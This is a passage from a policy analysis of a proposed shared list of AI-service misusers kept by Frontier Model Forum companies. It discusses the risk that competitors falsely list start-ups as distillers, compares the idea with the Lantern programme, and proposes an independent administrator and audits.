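The companies that would run the list also sell to businesses that compete with them. A start-up that sends thousands of test questions to a leading model may be comparing its own product with the model or copying the model, and the requests can look much the same. If one operator listed the start-up as a distiller and the others followed, the start-up could lose access to most of the best models at once. According to Just Security, no start-ups or smaller companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the companies that a mistaken listing could hurt most have no say in the rules.

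Lantern has less of this problem because many of its members, which include games companies, payment services and file-sharing sites, do not compete with each other, and none gains commercially from a false accusation of child abuse. An AI list could reduce the risk with an independent administrator, published criteria and an outside audit of whether members list rivals' accounts more often than other accounts.

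The risk would still vary with the kind of misuse. When an operator reports a phishing gang, the victims are other people and the operator has little to gain from a mistaken report. An operator reporting distillation is the alleged victim, the investigator and a competitor of the accused. Distillation is also the misuse for which there is the clearest public evidence that the Forum's members share information.
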